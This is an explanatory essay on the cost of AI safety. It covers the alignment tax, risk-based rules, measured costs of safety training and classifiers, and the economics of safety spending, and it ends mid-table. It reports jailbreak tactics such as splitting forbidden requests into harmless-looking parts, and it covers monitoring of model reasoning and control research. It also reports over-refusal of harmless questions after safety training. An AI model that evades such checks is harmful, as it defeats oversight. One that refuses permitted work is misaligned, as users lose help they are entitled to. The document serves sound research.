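# Should the cost of AI safety rise with a system's risk?

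## What safety costs are, and what it means to tie them to risk

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from harming people. It takes staff time, money and compute (the processing power of specialised chips), delays products, and sometimes makes a system less useful. Many people think that developers should bear more of this cost when their systems could do more harm, but they often mean quite different things by this and so differ on who should bear the cost and how much.

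Hardly anyone would give a spam filter, a program that screens job applicants and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) the same safety budget, but it is much harder to say what the budgets should depend on. When the spam filter fails, someone misses a message or sees an advert. The screening program decides which CVs a recruiter reads, so if it marks down older people, thousands of them lose a chance at a job and most never learn why. The frontier model works for hours on its own with access to the internet, and its mistakes can affect people who have never heard of its developer.

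### The extra cost of a safe system

The safety cost of a system is the extra compute, money and time it takes, and the performance it loses, compared with an equally useful system built without the safety work. Researchers also call this the "alignment tax" or "safety tax", alignment being the work of making a system pursue what people want it to pursue. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, popularized the term. "Tax" is a metaphor here for a burden that falls on the developer.

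Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from his time at OpenAI, divides the cost of alignment by what the developer gives up. The performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the researchers' time, the compute, and the pay for people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has just finished its main training, into one aligned enough to release.

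Leike proposes using compute to express the performance tax in money. If the aligned model needs T percent more computation when it is used to match the baseline's performance, the tax is T percent. A model that has to write two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100 percent. (For a model that writes four answers on one task in ten, Leike calculates a tax of 40 percent. Counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30 percent.) The conversion fails when more computation doesn't restore the performance lost to alignment. For example, a customer whose legitimate request the model refuses gains little from four refusals instead of one. The tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes makes a model better at what customers want.

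How much each kind of cost matters depends on the competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes nearly the same distinction, between competing on performance, on cost and on date. In one of its scenarios, a single AI project advances so quickly that it gains control over the future. A rival whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days later. In another scenario, AI comes to dominate the economy over several decades, and a 100-day delay hardly matters.

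There is also a mathematical definition of the performance part. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, observes that people had discussed the tax widely without characterising it formally, and defines it geometrically. The starting assumption is that a neural network represents concepts as directions in a space of many dimensions. Let $s$ be the direction, of length one, in which safety lies, and $C$ the subspace of directions on which the model's capabilities depend. The tax rate is the squared length of the projection of $s$ onto $C$:

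$$\|P_C s\|^2 = \cos^2 \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. At a right angle the rate is zero, and safety costs no performance. If $s$ lies wholly inside $C$ the rate is one, and any move towards safety disturbs some capability. The definition leaves out salaries and delays, and it is only as good as the assumption about directions.

Safety costs are harder to measure in practice. Most systems are never built without their safety measures, so the baseline for comparison is often a guess. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that telling the two kinds of research apart is harder, and that honest safety research can make models more capable. A developer that must report its safety spending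 therefore has some freedom in what it counts.

Some of these costs arise once, and others recur with every use. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for safety tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Designing a test and fitting it into a company's systems is a development cost, while the compute, time and people that each run takes are execution costs. Leike guesses that most of the development cost of aligning a language model does not depend on the model's size. So a technique developed for a frontier model may cost the maker of a small system very little. Per-use costs, however, grow with volume. A check that costs a hundredth of a cent per message would cost $100,000 a day for a spam filter that handles a billion messages a day.

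Whether a one-off cost stays one-off depends on the problem. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) contrasts fire-resistant building materials, which still work in much larger buildings, with computer security, where every advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack. Most problems have elements of both. Leike expects AI to resemble computer security at some point, because today's alignment methods rely on human judgement and people will no longer be able to judge the work of more capable models unaided. Developers would then have to pay again for new methods.

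The tax can range from nothing to the whole value of the system. If there is no tax, the safe version is as cheap and as good as the unsafe one, so a developer has no reason to release the unsafe one. If the tax takes all the value, the choice is between an unsafe system and none. Real systems presumably lie somewhere in between, and for these Christiano distinguishes two approaches, summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax*. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Tying the cost to risk belongs mainly to the first approach, but it might also help the second, since a developer facing a high tax has a reason to look for a cheaper method.

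### Risk, and what carries it

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's voluntary AI framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, similarly defines it as a "combination" of probability and severity. Neither specifies how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. By this measure, a one percent chance of a $20 billion loss counts the same as a certain loss of $200 million. Anyone who thinks the rare disaster is worse, because a society can't absorb it or can't undo it, will want a rule that gives severity more weight than multiplication does.

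It also matters who suffers the harm. An external cost is harm to people other than the developer and its customers, so the developer does not pay for it. Harm to customers does affect the developer's income, though imperfectly. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, so they will pay the supplier more for a safer model. But the supplier may still invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. Tsoy's model does not cover catastrophes. When the victims are strangers, their losses are not reflected in any fee the developer receives. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer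 AI Future*, describes this as a gap between private firms, which collect the rewards, and society, which bears the risks.

A rule based on risk must specify where the risk lies, and the AI Act does this in two ways. Some of its rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider has in mind, so they can treat a program for screening applicants differently from one for sorting email even if the code is much the same. Others depend on "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever their use. A frontier model used only to sort email would therefore be low-risk by its purpose but high-risk by its capabilities. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, argue that a test must take both into account, since the danger depends on the model, who has access to it and what it connects to.

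Risk can also vary between a single system's actions. Most of what an autonomous model does in a day is harmless, and a few actions, such as changing a password or sending money, carry nearly all the danger. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests saving the expensive precautions for those few. Making one action in a thousand 100 times as expensive adds only about 10 percent to the total cost, provided that someone can identify the right action beforehand.

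Safety costs can also be tied to the developer. Gan cites two examples of a fixed share. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, and Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A bigger company would devote more to safety under either share, but the share doesn't change with risk, so a firm that made only spam filters would have to devote the same fraction as one that trained frontier models.

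### Four proposals under one name

The most literal proposal is to spend on safety in proportion to risk. A strict version would fix safety spending at some percentage of expected harm. NIST gives similar but looser advice, that organisations should set their priorities and resources by the assessed level of risk, and it names no ratio. A fixed percentage would determine how much an organisation spends, but would largely leave open how safe the system is afterwards.

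Another way to tie costs to risk is to impose stricter duties on riskier systems. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, says in *Risk levels* that the AI Act regulates applications more strictly the higher their risk, and it gives spam filters as an example of a system with hardly any obligations. The law sets out what a developer must do, such as keep records or run tests, and the cost of safety is the cost of complying. This approach can be confused with "proportionality," which in EU law limits the regulator, as Mougan and colleagues explain. A measure has to serve its aim, there must be no equally effective measure that burdens people less, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Requiring an expensive test of a very dangerous model fails that standard if a cheaper test would reveal as much.

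A rule can also require every system to have the same residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safety measures. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, require residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no number, so this is at most a loose version of a common standard. A common standard usually makes safety cost more for riskier systems. Cotton-Barratt draws this as contour lines, each showing how much safety investment it takes to stay within one level of risk as a technology grows more capable. A dangerous system that is easy to fix could still cost less to make safe than a milder one that is hard to fix.

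The last proposal is to charge developers for the harm they cause. The developer then bears the external cost and decides how much to spend on safety to reduce the charge. A fine for breaking a safety rule differs because the developer owes it even if no one was harmed, and owes nothing for harm it caused while obeying the rule. Arbel's tax proposal relies on penalties for non-compliance and credits for safety research, so it is closer to enforcing and subsidising duties than to charging for harm.

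### The bills for the three systems

Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose that in a year, without any safety work, the spam filter has a 10 percent chance of doing $100,000 of harm, the applicant screener a 10 percent chance of doing $20 million, and the frontier model a 1 percent chance of doing $20 billion. All of the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose also that each halving of a system's expected harm costs its developer a fixed sum, and that developers can't pay for part of a halving.

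| | Spam filter | Applicant screener | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm before safety work | $10,000 | $2 million | $200 million |
| Price of each halving | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Bill if developers spend a tenth of expected harm | $1,000 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Bill if the law sets duties by class (assumed) | nothing | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Bill if expected harm may not exceed $1 million | nothing | $100,000 | $80 million |
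| Bill if developers pay for harm | $10,000 in expected charges | $400,000 for safety, $125,000 in expected charges | $40 million for safety, $12.5 million in expected charges |

Of the four rules, the common standard is the cheapest for the screener and the most expensive for the frontier model, so a developer's view of "risk-based" rules may well depend on which rule it has in mind and what it sells. Spending in proportion to risk halves the harm from the screener and the frontier model twice each. The frontier model therefore stays a hundred times as harmful as the screener, even though the spending looks fair. The $1,000 spent on the spam filter doesn't reduce its harm at all. If the filter's developer is charged for harm instead, it does better to pay the charge than to spend $10,000 to save $5,000.

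These results depend heavily on what it costs to reduce harm. If halving the frontier model's expected harm cost $150 million instead of $10 million, a developer that spent in proportion to risk would buy no reduction. Neither would a developer that pays for harm, since the first halving would save it only $100 million. Meeting the common standard would cost $1.2 billion, and the model would stay off the market if it earned less than that.

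The last row of the table also averages over very unequal years. If the frontier developer's $40 million of safety work lowers the probability of disaster, the developer owes nothing in 1,599 years out of 1,600 and $20 billion in the other. A company worth less than $20 billion cannot pay in full, and the part it cannot pay gives it no reason to be careful.

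## What safety measures cost, and applying them only where risk is high

The figures in that example were invented. Researchers have measured the actual burden of a few technical safeguards, and it ranges from about one percent of a model's computing costs to two thirds of its score on reasoning tests. These measurements exclude a company's overall spending on safety research and legal compliance. Some safeguards affect everything a model does, but a developer can greatly reduce the total burden of others by applying them only to the requests that need them.

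### Ability lost in training

OpenAI encountered the performance tax in 2022, when it trained its language model GPT-3 to do what users asked and called the resulting models InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' answers, and how the researchers then trained the models towards answers that people would rank highly. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. But the training also made the model worse at some things it had done well before, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English.

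Mixing some of GPT-3's original training material into the new training reduced the losses on every test and raised the model above GPT-3 on one of them, though it still trailed on reading comprehension and translation. Increasing the penalty for drifting away from the starting model was simpler, but it never fully restored the reading scores. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

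InstructGPT was cheap partly because OpenAI required little of it on safety. It followed most instructions even when they could lead to harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill, and it has been more expensive for a newer kind of model.

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of a set of test questions and averaged 63.4 percent on tests of mathematics and science. Training it on examples that refused after a short, fixed thought reduced harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but it also reduced the average score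 to 32.5 percent, lower than the model had scored before it was trained to reason. Training it instead on examples that reasoned at length reduced the score only to 56.3 percent, but harmful answers fell only to 30.8 percent.

Each run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the drawback was almost entirely lost ability. Sometimes ability fell without any gain in safety. On another of the models tested, the long examples lowered the science score by eight points and left the rate of harmful answers roughly unchanged.

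Training a model on a thousand refusals can make it worse at mathematics. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that this happens because the examples usually come from another model, which reasons in a different style, so training on them pulls the model away from its own. They had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training, and discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task. In a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, training on the original short refusals lowered the average score from 57.8 to 18.5 percent, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it to 48.7 percent. The share of safe answers, which was 38.3 percent before any safety training, rose to 99.5 percent with the original examples and 96.3 percent with the rewritten ones. Rewriting helped much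 less with another set of examples, where it recovered about three of the 17 points lost.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure itself. At each step they compute one change to the model that would improve safety, $g_s$, and another that would improve reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

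$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\; g_r.$$

The inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative when the two changes conflict. When it is zero or positive, there is no correction and the safety change is applied in full. This is close to Young's geometric definition of the tax. The correction protects reasoning exactly only in the limit of very small steps, but the researchers also bound the damage that larger steps can do.

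They describe the result as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", and the averages mostly support this. The average for a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 65.5 to 64.8 percent, while the average for one with 14 billion rose by half a point. DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model in these experiments at 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. The 7-billion model lost six points on one of its two coding tests, which small gains elsewhere offset in the average. The correction seems to explain only a little of the success, since leaving it out lowered the score by about two and a half points on one mathematics test and about one point on that same coding test.

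The larger cost appears in refusals. On harmless questions of the kind that a cautious model mistakes for harmful ones, the 7-billion model originally refused 4.7 percent. After the safety training it refused 47.7 percent, and further training on harmless examples brought this down to 22.3. The nearly unchanged reasoning score seems to belong to the version that refused 47.7 percent, because the safety scores reported for the two are identical. Someone who asks that model a mathematics problem loses almost nothing, while someone with an innocent question that sounds dangerous has an even chance of getting no answer. (Ordinary users ask such questions rarely, so the rate in daily use would be much lower.)

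The experiments use different models and tests, so their losses of 39 points, nine and less than one may not form a trend. Xie and Sun both tried an existing set of safety examples called STAR-1 on a 7-billion-parameter model, and Xie's model lost 17 points while Sun's lost four. The results do show that the tax depends heavily on method, so a developer whose model has just lost a third of its ability to safety training may have chosen a poor technique. They also fit Cotton-Barratt's comparison with computer security. OpenAI had largely dealt with the tax on GPT-3 by 2022, and three years later a new kind of model needed new remedies.

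### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that reads what users ask and what the main model answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. Running the classifier adds to the cost of every use.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic developed to block people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checked the request, and another scored the answer as it appeared and could stop it partway. A first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) by outside testers, but it refused far too many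 harmless requests. An improved version, which the researchers tested on chemical weapons, refused over 95 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It needed 23.7 percent more compute and raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's own summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that this rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to about 19 extra refusals.

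A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, starting with their own build of the earlier one. In the table, a "serious weakness" is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than half of the testers' forbidden questions.

| Design | Compute (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
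|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costly one if it flags something | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, costly classifier if it flags something | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first change made the system safer and more expensive. The savings came from checking in two stages. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a better classifier three times its size. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because a flag at the first stage leads only to a second check. Despite its size, the small classifier accounted for 77 percent of the remaining cost because it ran on all traffic.

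The last design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to internal numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier, so the first stage adds almost no computation. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent.

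Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, one of the company's larger models. The extra compute for this safeguard therefore fell by a factor of more than twenty in about a year, the clearest fall in any of these costs. The percentage would presumably be higher for a small model, because the second-stage classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it protects.

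The evidence for the other improvements is weaker. Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05. The fall is about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the earlier design, and the two designs in the middle of the table refused less than the final one. The 5.1 weaknesses per million come from a single success in 198,000 attempts, so a second success would have doubled the rate. The final design is certainly much cheaper than the others, but it is less clear whether it is also harder to break than the two before it.

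### Keeping the reasoning readable

A reasoning model's written steps are useful for safety because a person or a program can read them and catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. This works only if the text is legible and contains the information needed to spot the plan. Training can make the text less legible and less informative. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. A reward for keeping to one language stopped this. The model's mathematics scores stayed about the same, and its coding scores fell slightly.

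Another experiment found a larger loss of performance. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose reasoning became very easy to monitor after training on instruction-following tasks, but whose performance dropped substantially. The relationship between performance and monitorability varied, though. In one model, reasoning became harder to monitor as performance in mathematics improved, but easier to monitor as performance in code improved.

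Developers can also repair reasoning that has become hard to read. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a further round of training that substantially restores what a monitor can learn, including in models that had learned to keep their reasoning short. Such models drop whatever they don't need for the answer, even if the monitor needs it. Keeping reasoning readable can therefore add a cost that benchmark scores don't show. If a developer could halve the length of its model's reasoning without losing accuracy but keeps the long version for the monitor, it pays for twice as much text as the task requires. On Leike's measure, that is a tax of 100 percent on that part of the work. It is hard to say whether this cost is falling, because the experiments on readability don't share a measure of cost.

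### A hundred times the cost for one action in a thousand

If safety training makes a model less capable, it does so for every user, dangerous or not. Checks made while the model is in use are more flexible because the developer can choose which actions to check. The June 2026 post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* therefore suggests that developers save expensive precautions for the few dangerous actions. According to the post, catastrophic risk may lie in less than 1 percent of tasks, so a company wouldn't have to pay for these precautions on every action. The post says that people assume it would when they make the common objection that a company paying for expensive safety measures will lose its customers to one that doesn't.

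There are several ways to spend a hundred times as much on one action. The post mentions the control research of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they can't be trusted. A developer could instead give the action to a different model that people have vetted more thoroughly or that is easier to understand. The post also describes hypothetical rules under which only certain expensive, approved agents (models that act on their own) may carry out the most sensitive decisions in AI development.

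The arithmetic is simple. Let an ordinary action cost one unit, let $s$ be the share of actions that get the special treatment, and let $m$ be the number of times more that a treated action costs. The average action then costs $(1-s) + sm$, so the overhead is

$$s(m-1).$$

In the post's example, one action in a thousand costs 100 times as much as usual, which raises the total cost by 0.001 × 99, or 9.9 percent. A company might well accept that increase, especially if its customers value the extra reliability.

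But $s$ is the share of actions that the developer treats, which is nearly always larger than the share that needs treatment. Suppose 0.1 percent of actions are dangerous, and a detector has to flag 1 percent of all actions to catch them. The overhead is then 99 percent, so the system costs about twice as much to run. The detector is quite good, since it lets through 99.1 percent of harmless actions, but dangerous actions are so rare that it still raises nine false alarms for every dangerous action it catches.

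| Share of actions treated | Overhead at 2 times the cost | At 10 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 5.5% | 5.5% | 49.5% | 544.5% |

The bottom row uses the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe sent to the second stage. At that rate, a developer keeping overhead below 10 percent could spend at most 2.8 times the usual amount on a flagged action. The comparison is a little unfair to the proposal, because Anthropic could let its probe flag traffic readily when the second check was inexpensive. If the treatment cost 100 times as much, Anthropic would presumably have set the probe to flag less and accepted more misses.

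Adding more stages would reduce the overhead. Suppose the 5.5 percent of actions first get a check that costs as much as the action, and this check passes only 0.2 percent of all actions on to the hundredfold treatment. The overhead is then 5.5 percent plus 19.8 percent, or about 25 percent. That is far less than 545 percent but still two and a half times what the post suggests, and each stage is another chance to let something dangerous through.

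The formula can also underestimate the total cost because it leaves out detection and counts all actions as equally large. Detection made up most of the expense of Anthropic's two-stage system before the probe. The post gives frontier model development as an example of critical work, and such tasks can use a great deal of compute. If the riskiest 0.1 percent of tasks use 2 percent of the compute, treating them at 100 times the usual cost adds 198 percent to the total.

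### Missed cases and scattered harm

The safety gained from this spending depends on what the detector misses. The frontier model in the earlier example has an expected harm of $200 million a year. If the detector catches the actions responsible for 90 percent of that harm, the remaining risk is $20 million a year, even if the expensive treatment works perfectly. To meet the common standard of $1 million, the detector would have to catch 99.5 percent. A developer can usually catch more by flagging more actions, but this raises the overhead. The misses also won't be random, because people who want dangerous help will look for requests that get through.

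Some harm is also hard to detect in any single action. Anthropic found that some attackers split a forbidden request into parts that looked harmless on their own, while others disguised the answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The company therefore moved to a classifier that checks both sides of the exchange. This halved the rate of serious weaknesses but at first used 50 percent more compute. Even that classifier checks only one conversation at a time. If someone spreads the work over several conversations, or an agent takes hundreds of ordinary steps towards a bad end, an expensive check may find nothing wrong at any step. The developer would have to examine whole tasks or a user's whole history, so a larger share of the work would need checking. The post's author concedes that the proposal fails if risk is spread widely across tasks, but doubts that it will be, given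 decent efforts to contain it.

One such effort is to arrange the work so that dangerous actions have to pass through a few points. The post compares this to the way companies handle their bank accounts. A few trusted people can make payments and everyone else sends them requests, which is different from giving every employee access and watching for suspicious transfers. An AI agent could likewise be free to read, calculate and draft, while any payment or change to an important database went through a gate with the expensive checks. The gate would treat every payment as dangerous, so nobody would have to recognise a dangerous action among thousands of harmless ones. The number of payments would then determine $s$. A long series of innocent-looking steps would also be less of a problem if it had to end in a payment.

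This works best when harm requires a particular kind of action and the developer controls every route to it. It does little to stop a system from sharing dangerous knowledge, because harmful explanations come out as text, just as harmless answers do. Developers still need a way to tell the two apart.

A reader of the post objected that companies already do much of this, since they run classifiers on every request and put fewer controls on weaker models. The reply was that those classifiers mainly refuse obviously hazardous requests. The proposal also covers legitimate work in which a mistake would be disastrous, such as changing a nuclear weapons programme's database. Refusing that work does not help the people who need it done, but they might gladly pay 100 times the price to have it done reliably.

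### Different safeguards for different customers

Companies already offer the same model with more than one level of protection. Anthropic releases one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities, which could help someone break into computer systems. The general release refuses advanced requests of this kind. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

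Such arrangements let a developer train one expensive model and vary only the protections around it. They also avoid part of the detection problem. Vetting a customer may be slow and costly, but the developer does it only once, whereas a detector has to classify every action. If most people who need the dangerous capabilities work in a few hundred organisations, even a very thorough check of each organisation would add little to the cost of a model with millions of users.

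The restriction hurts legitimate users outside the group. A hospital's security team that wants to test its own network may get the same refusal as a criminal, which makes the model useless to the team for that task. Inside the group, the risk depends on how well the developer has chosen its customers and how well they guard their accounts. Under the post's approach, the hospital could instead buy a slower and much more expensive agent that does the work under close supervision. The post predicts that if someone offered more robust agents at 100 times today's price, customers would use them for some of their most important work.

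## Whether the best level of safety spending rises with risk

A customer who pays 100 times the usual price for a delicate job has judged the extra safety worth the money, but might have thought the same at 50 or 500 times the price, so the choice doesn't show how much spending is best. Economists work that out by comparing the cost of a little more safety with the harm it would prevent. By this measure, the best level of spending usually rises with risk, but more slowly than the risk itself. It can also fall to zero at the highest levels of risk if safety work barely reduces the danger.

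### Until the last dollar prevents a dollar of harm

Let $z$ be the amount spent on safety and $H(z)$ the expected harm that remains afterwards. Society bears both, so the best $z$ is the one that makes their sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; z + H(z).$$

Spending another dollar lowers the total by two dollars if it prevents three dollars of harm, but raises the total by 60 cents if it prevents only 40 cents of harm. As long as each dollar prevents less harm than the one before, the best amount to spend is the amount at which the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm, or $-H'(z) = 1$. If even the first dollar prevents less than that, the best amount is zero.

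Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied this rule to a company that wants to protect a set of information, such as its customer list. They assumed formulas for how quickly spending lowers the chance of a breach, and did not measure any. In the simplest version of one formula, with all amounts in millions of dollars, an expected harm of $E$ falls to

$$H(z) = \frac{E}{1+z}.$$

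The first million spent on safety halves the harm, and the second reduces it to a third of its original level. The best level of spending $z$ is where $E/(1+z)^2$ equals one, which gives $z = \sqrt{E} - 1$, or zero if $E$ is below one.

| Expected harm without safety work | Best spending | Spending as a share of that harm | Remaining harm | Spending plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 3 |
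| 100 | 9 | 9% | 10 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1% | 100 | 199 |

The best level of safety spending is 99 times as high for the most dangerous of these systems as for the mildest, although the most dangerous would do 2,500 times as much harm if nothing were spent. A developer that always spent 25 percent of that potential harm would spend $2.5 billion on the most dangerous system, and the last million would prevent about $1,600 of harm. Even when spending is at its best level for each system, the remaining harm rises from $2 million for the mildest to $100 million for the most dangerous.

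An organisation can use the same reasoning to divide a budget that is too small. Suppose it has $53 million for the two larger systems in the table. It does best to spend $4 million on the milder system and $49 million on the more dangerous one, because the last dollar spent on each then prevents $4 of harm. If it divided the money in proportion to expected harm, the milder system would get about $500,000. The last dollar would then prevent $43 of harm on the milder system and $3.50 on the more dangerous one, and the total remaining harm would be $253 million instead of $220 million.

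Spending in strict proportion to a system's expected harm is best when the cost of each halving of that harm also rises in proportion to it. In the earlier example of the applicant screener and the frontier model, each halving cost 5 percent of the system's original expected harm, so developers that had to pay for all the harm spent the same share, 20 percent, on both. When a halving costs the same for every system, a tenfold increase in harm justifies only three or four more halvings.

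How fast the best amount rises depends on how quickly safety work reduces harm. Tsoy uses nearly the same formula as Gordon and Loeb for a language model's everyday errors, and bases it on how models improve with more training data. The harm that training can remove is inversely proportional to the number of safety examples raised to a power $\beta$, which is larger when the model learns safety more easily. The best investment by the companies that use the model is then proportional to the stakes raised to the power $1/(1+\beta)$. Doubling the stakes raises the best investment by 41 percent if $\beta$ is 1, and by 88 percent if it is 0.1. So spending should follow risk most closely where the model learns safety slowly, as long as the work is still worth doing.

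These formulas also apply only if a developer can start by spending a very small amount. Many safety costs are fixed, such as the price of designing a test or hiring someone to keep records. In the table, the best spending on the mildest system lowers the total from $4 million to $3 million, so adding a fixed cost of $1.5 million would make it better to spend nothing. For the system with an expected harm of $100 million, the same fixed cost would be small compared with the $81 million saved. This is a reasonable argument for exempting low-risk systems instead of giving them a smaller version of the duties for dangerous ones.

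### The Hand formula

American courts have used a similar comparison to decide whether someone was careless. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had been away for 21 hours, and nobody noticed the leak.

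Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the bargee's absence counted against the barge's owner. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the injury $L$ she would then do, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. The owner would be liable if

$$B < PL.$$

The duty therefore grows with the danger. A barge owner must take more care in a storm, or in a harbour where crews constantly move moored barges. Hand held that the owner in this case should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left open whether that was also necessary at night. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

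Read literally, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected harm. Suppose a system's expected harm is $99 million and a precaution costing $1 million would reduce it by $990,000. Under the literal formula, the developer would be negligent for omitting a precaution that costs more than it saves. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* avoids this by counting only the reduction in expected accident cost as the benefit. *Legal Theory* likewise says courts should look at each additional precaution, not the total for all of them. Feldman and Kim (2002) show that Hand's own rule differs from the version economists now use, in which care can vary by small steps. The modern version amounts to the marginal rule, applied to one precaution at a time.

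After an accident, a court may also be tempted to ignore how unlikely the accident was. In an example from *Legal Theory*, a fire destroys a neighbour's house, causing a $10,000 loss. The fire had a 1% chance of happening, so its expected cost was only $100. A $9,999 precaution would have cost far more than that, even though it would have cost less than the actual loss.

Lawyers disagree about how well the Hand formula describes the law. *Sleight of Hand* accepts that costs and probabilities are often good reasons for or against a precaution, but denies that due care in American negligence law means weighing them. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* objects to adding up everyone's costs and benefits. It discusses the plaintiff Calles, who argued that childproofing a cigarette lighter would have added only cents to its price, while the expected loss to a person with children was far greater.

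The objection matters for an AI system with very many users. A safeguard might cost each of 100 million users a dollar and prevent $50 million of expected harm to 1,000 people. The marginal rule as economists use it would reject this safeguard because its total cost is twice its benefit. But each user would pay only a dollar, while each of the 1,000 people would be spared an expected $50,000 of harm, and I doubt that most people would reject it.

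### Where safety work barely helps

Gordon and Loeb's other formula leads to a stranger result. A loss of 100 (again in millions of dollars) occurs with probability $v$ if the company spends nothing, and spending $z$ lowers the probability to $v^{1+z}$. The quantity to minimise is $z + 100\,v^{1+z}$, and where it pays to spend anything, the best amount is

$$z = \frac{\ln(-100 \ln v)}{-\ln v} - 1.$$

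| Probability of the loss without spending | Harm prevented by the first million | Best spending | Remaining expected harm | Spending plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 30.8 |
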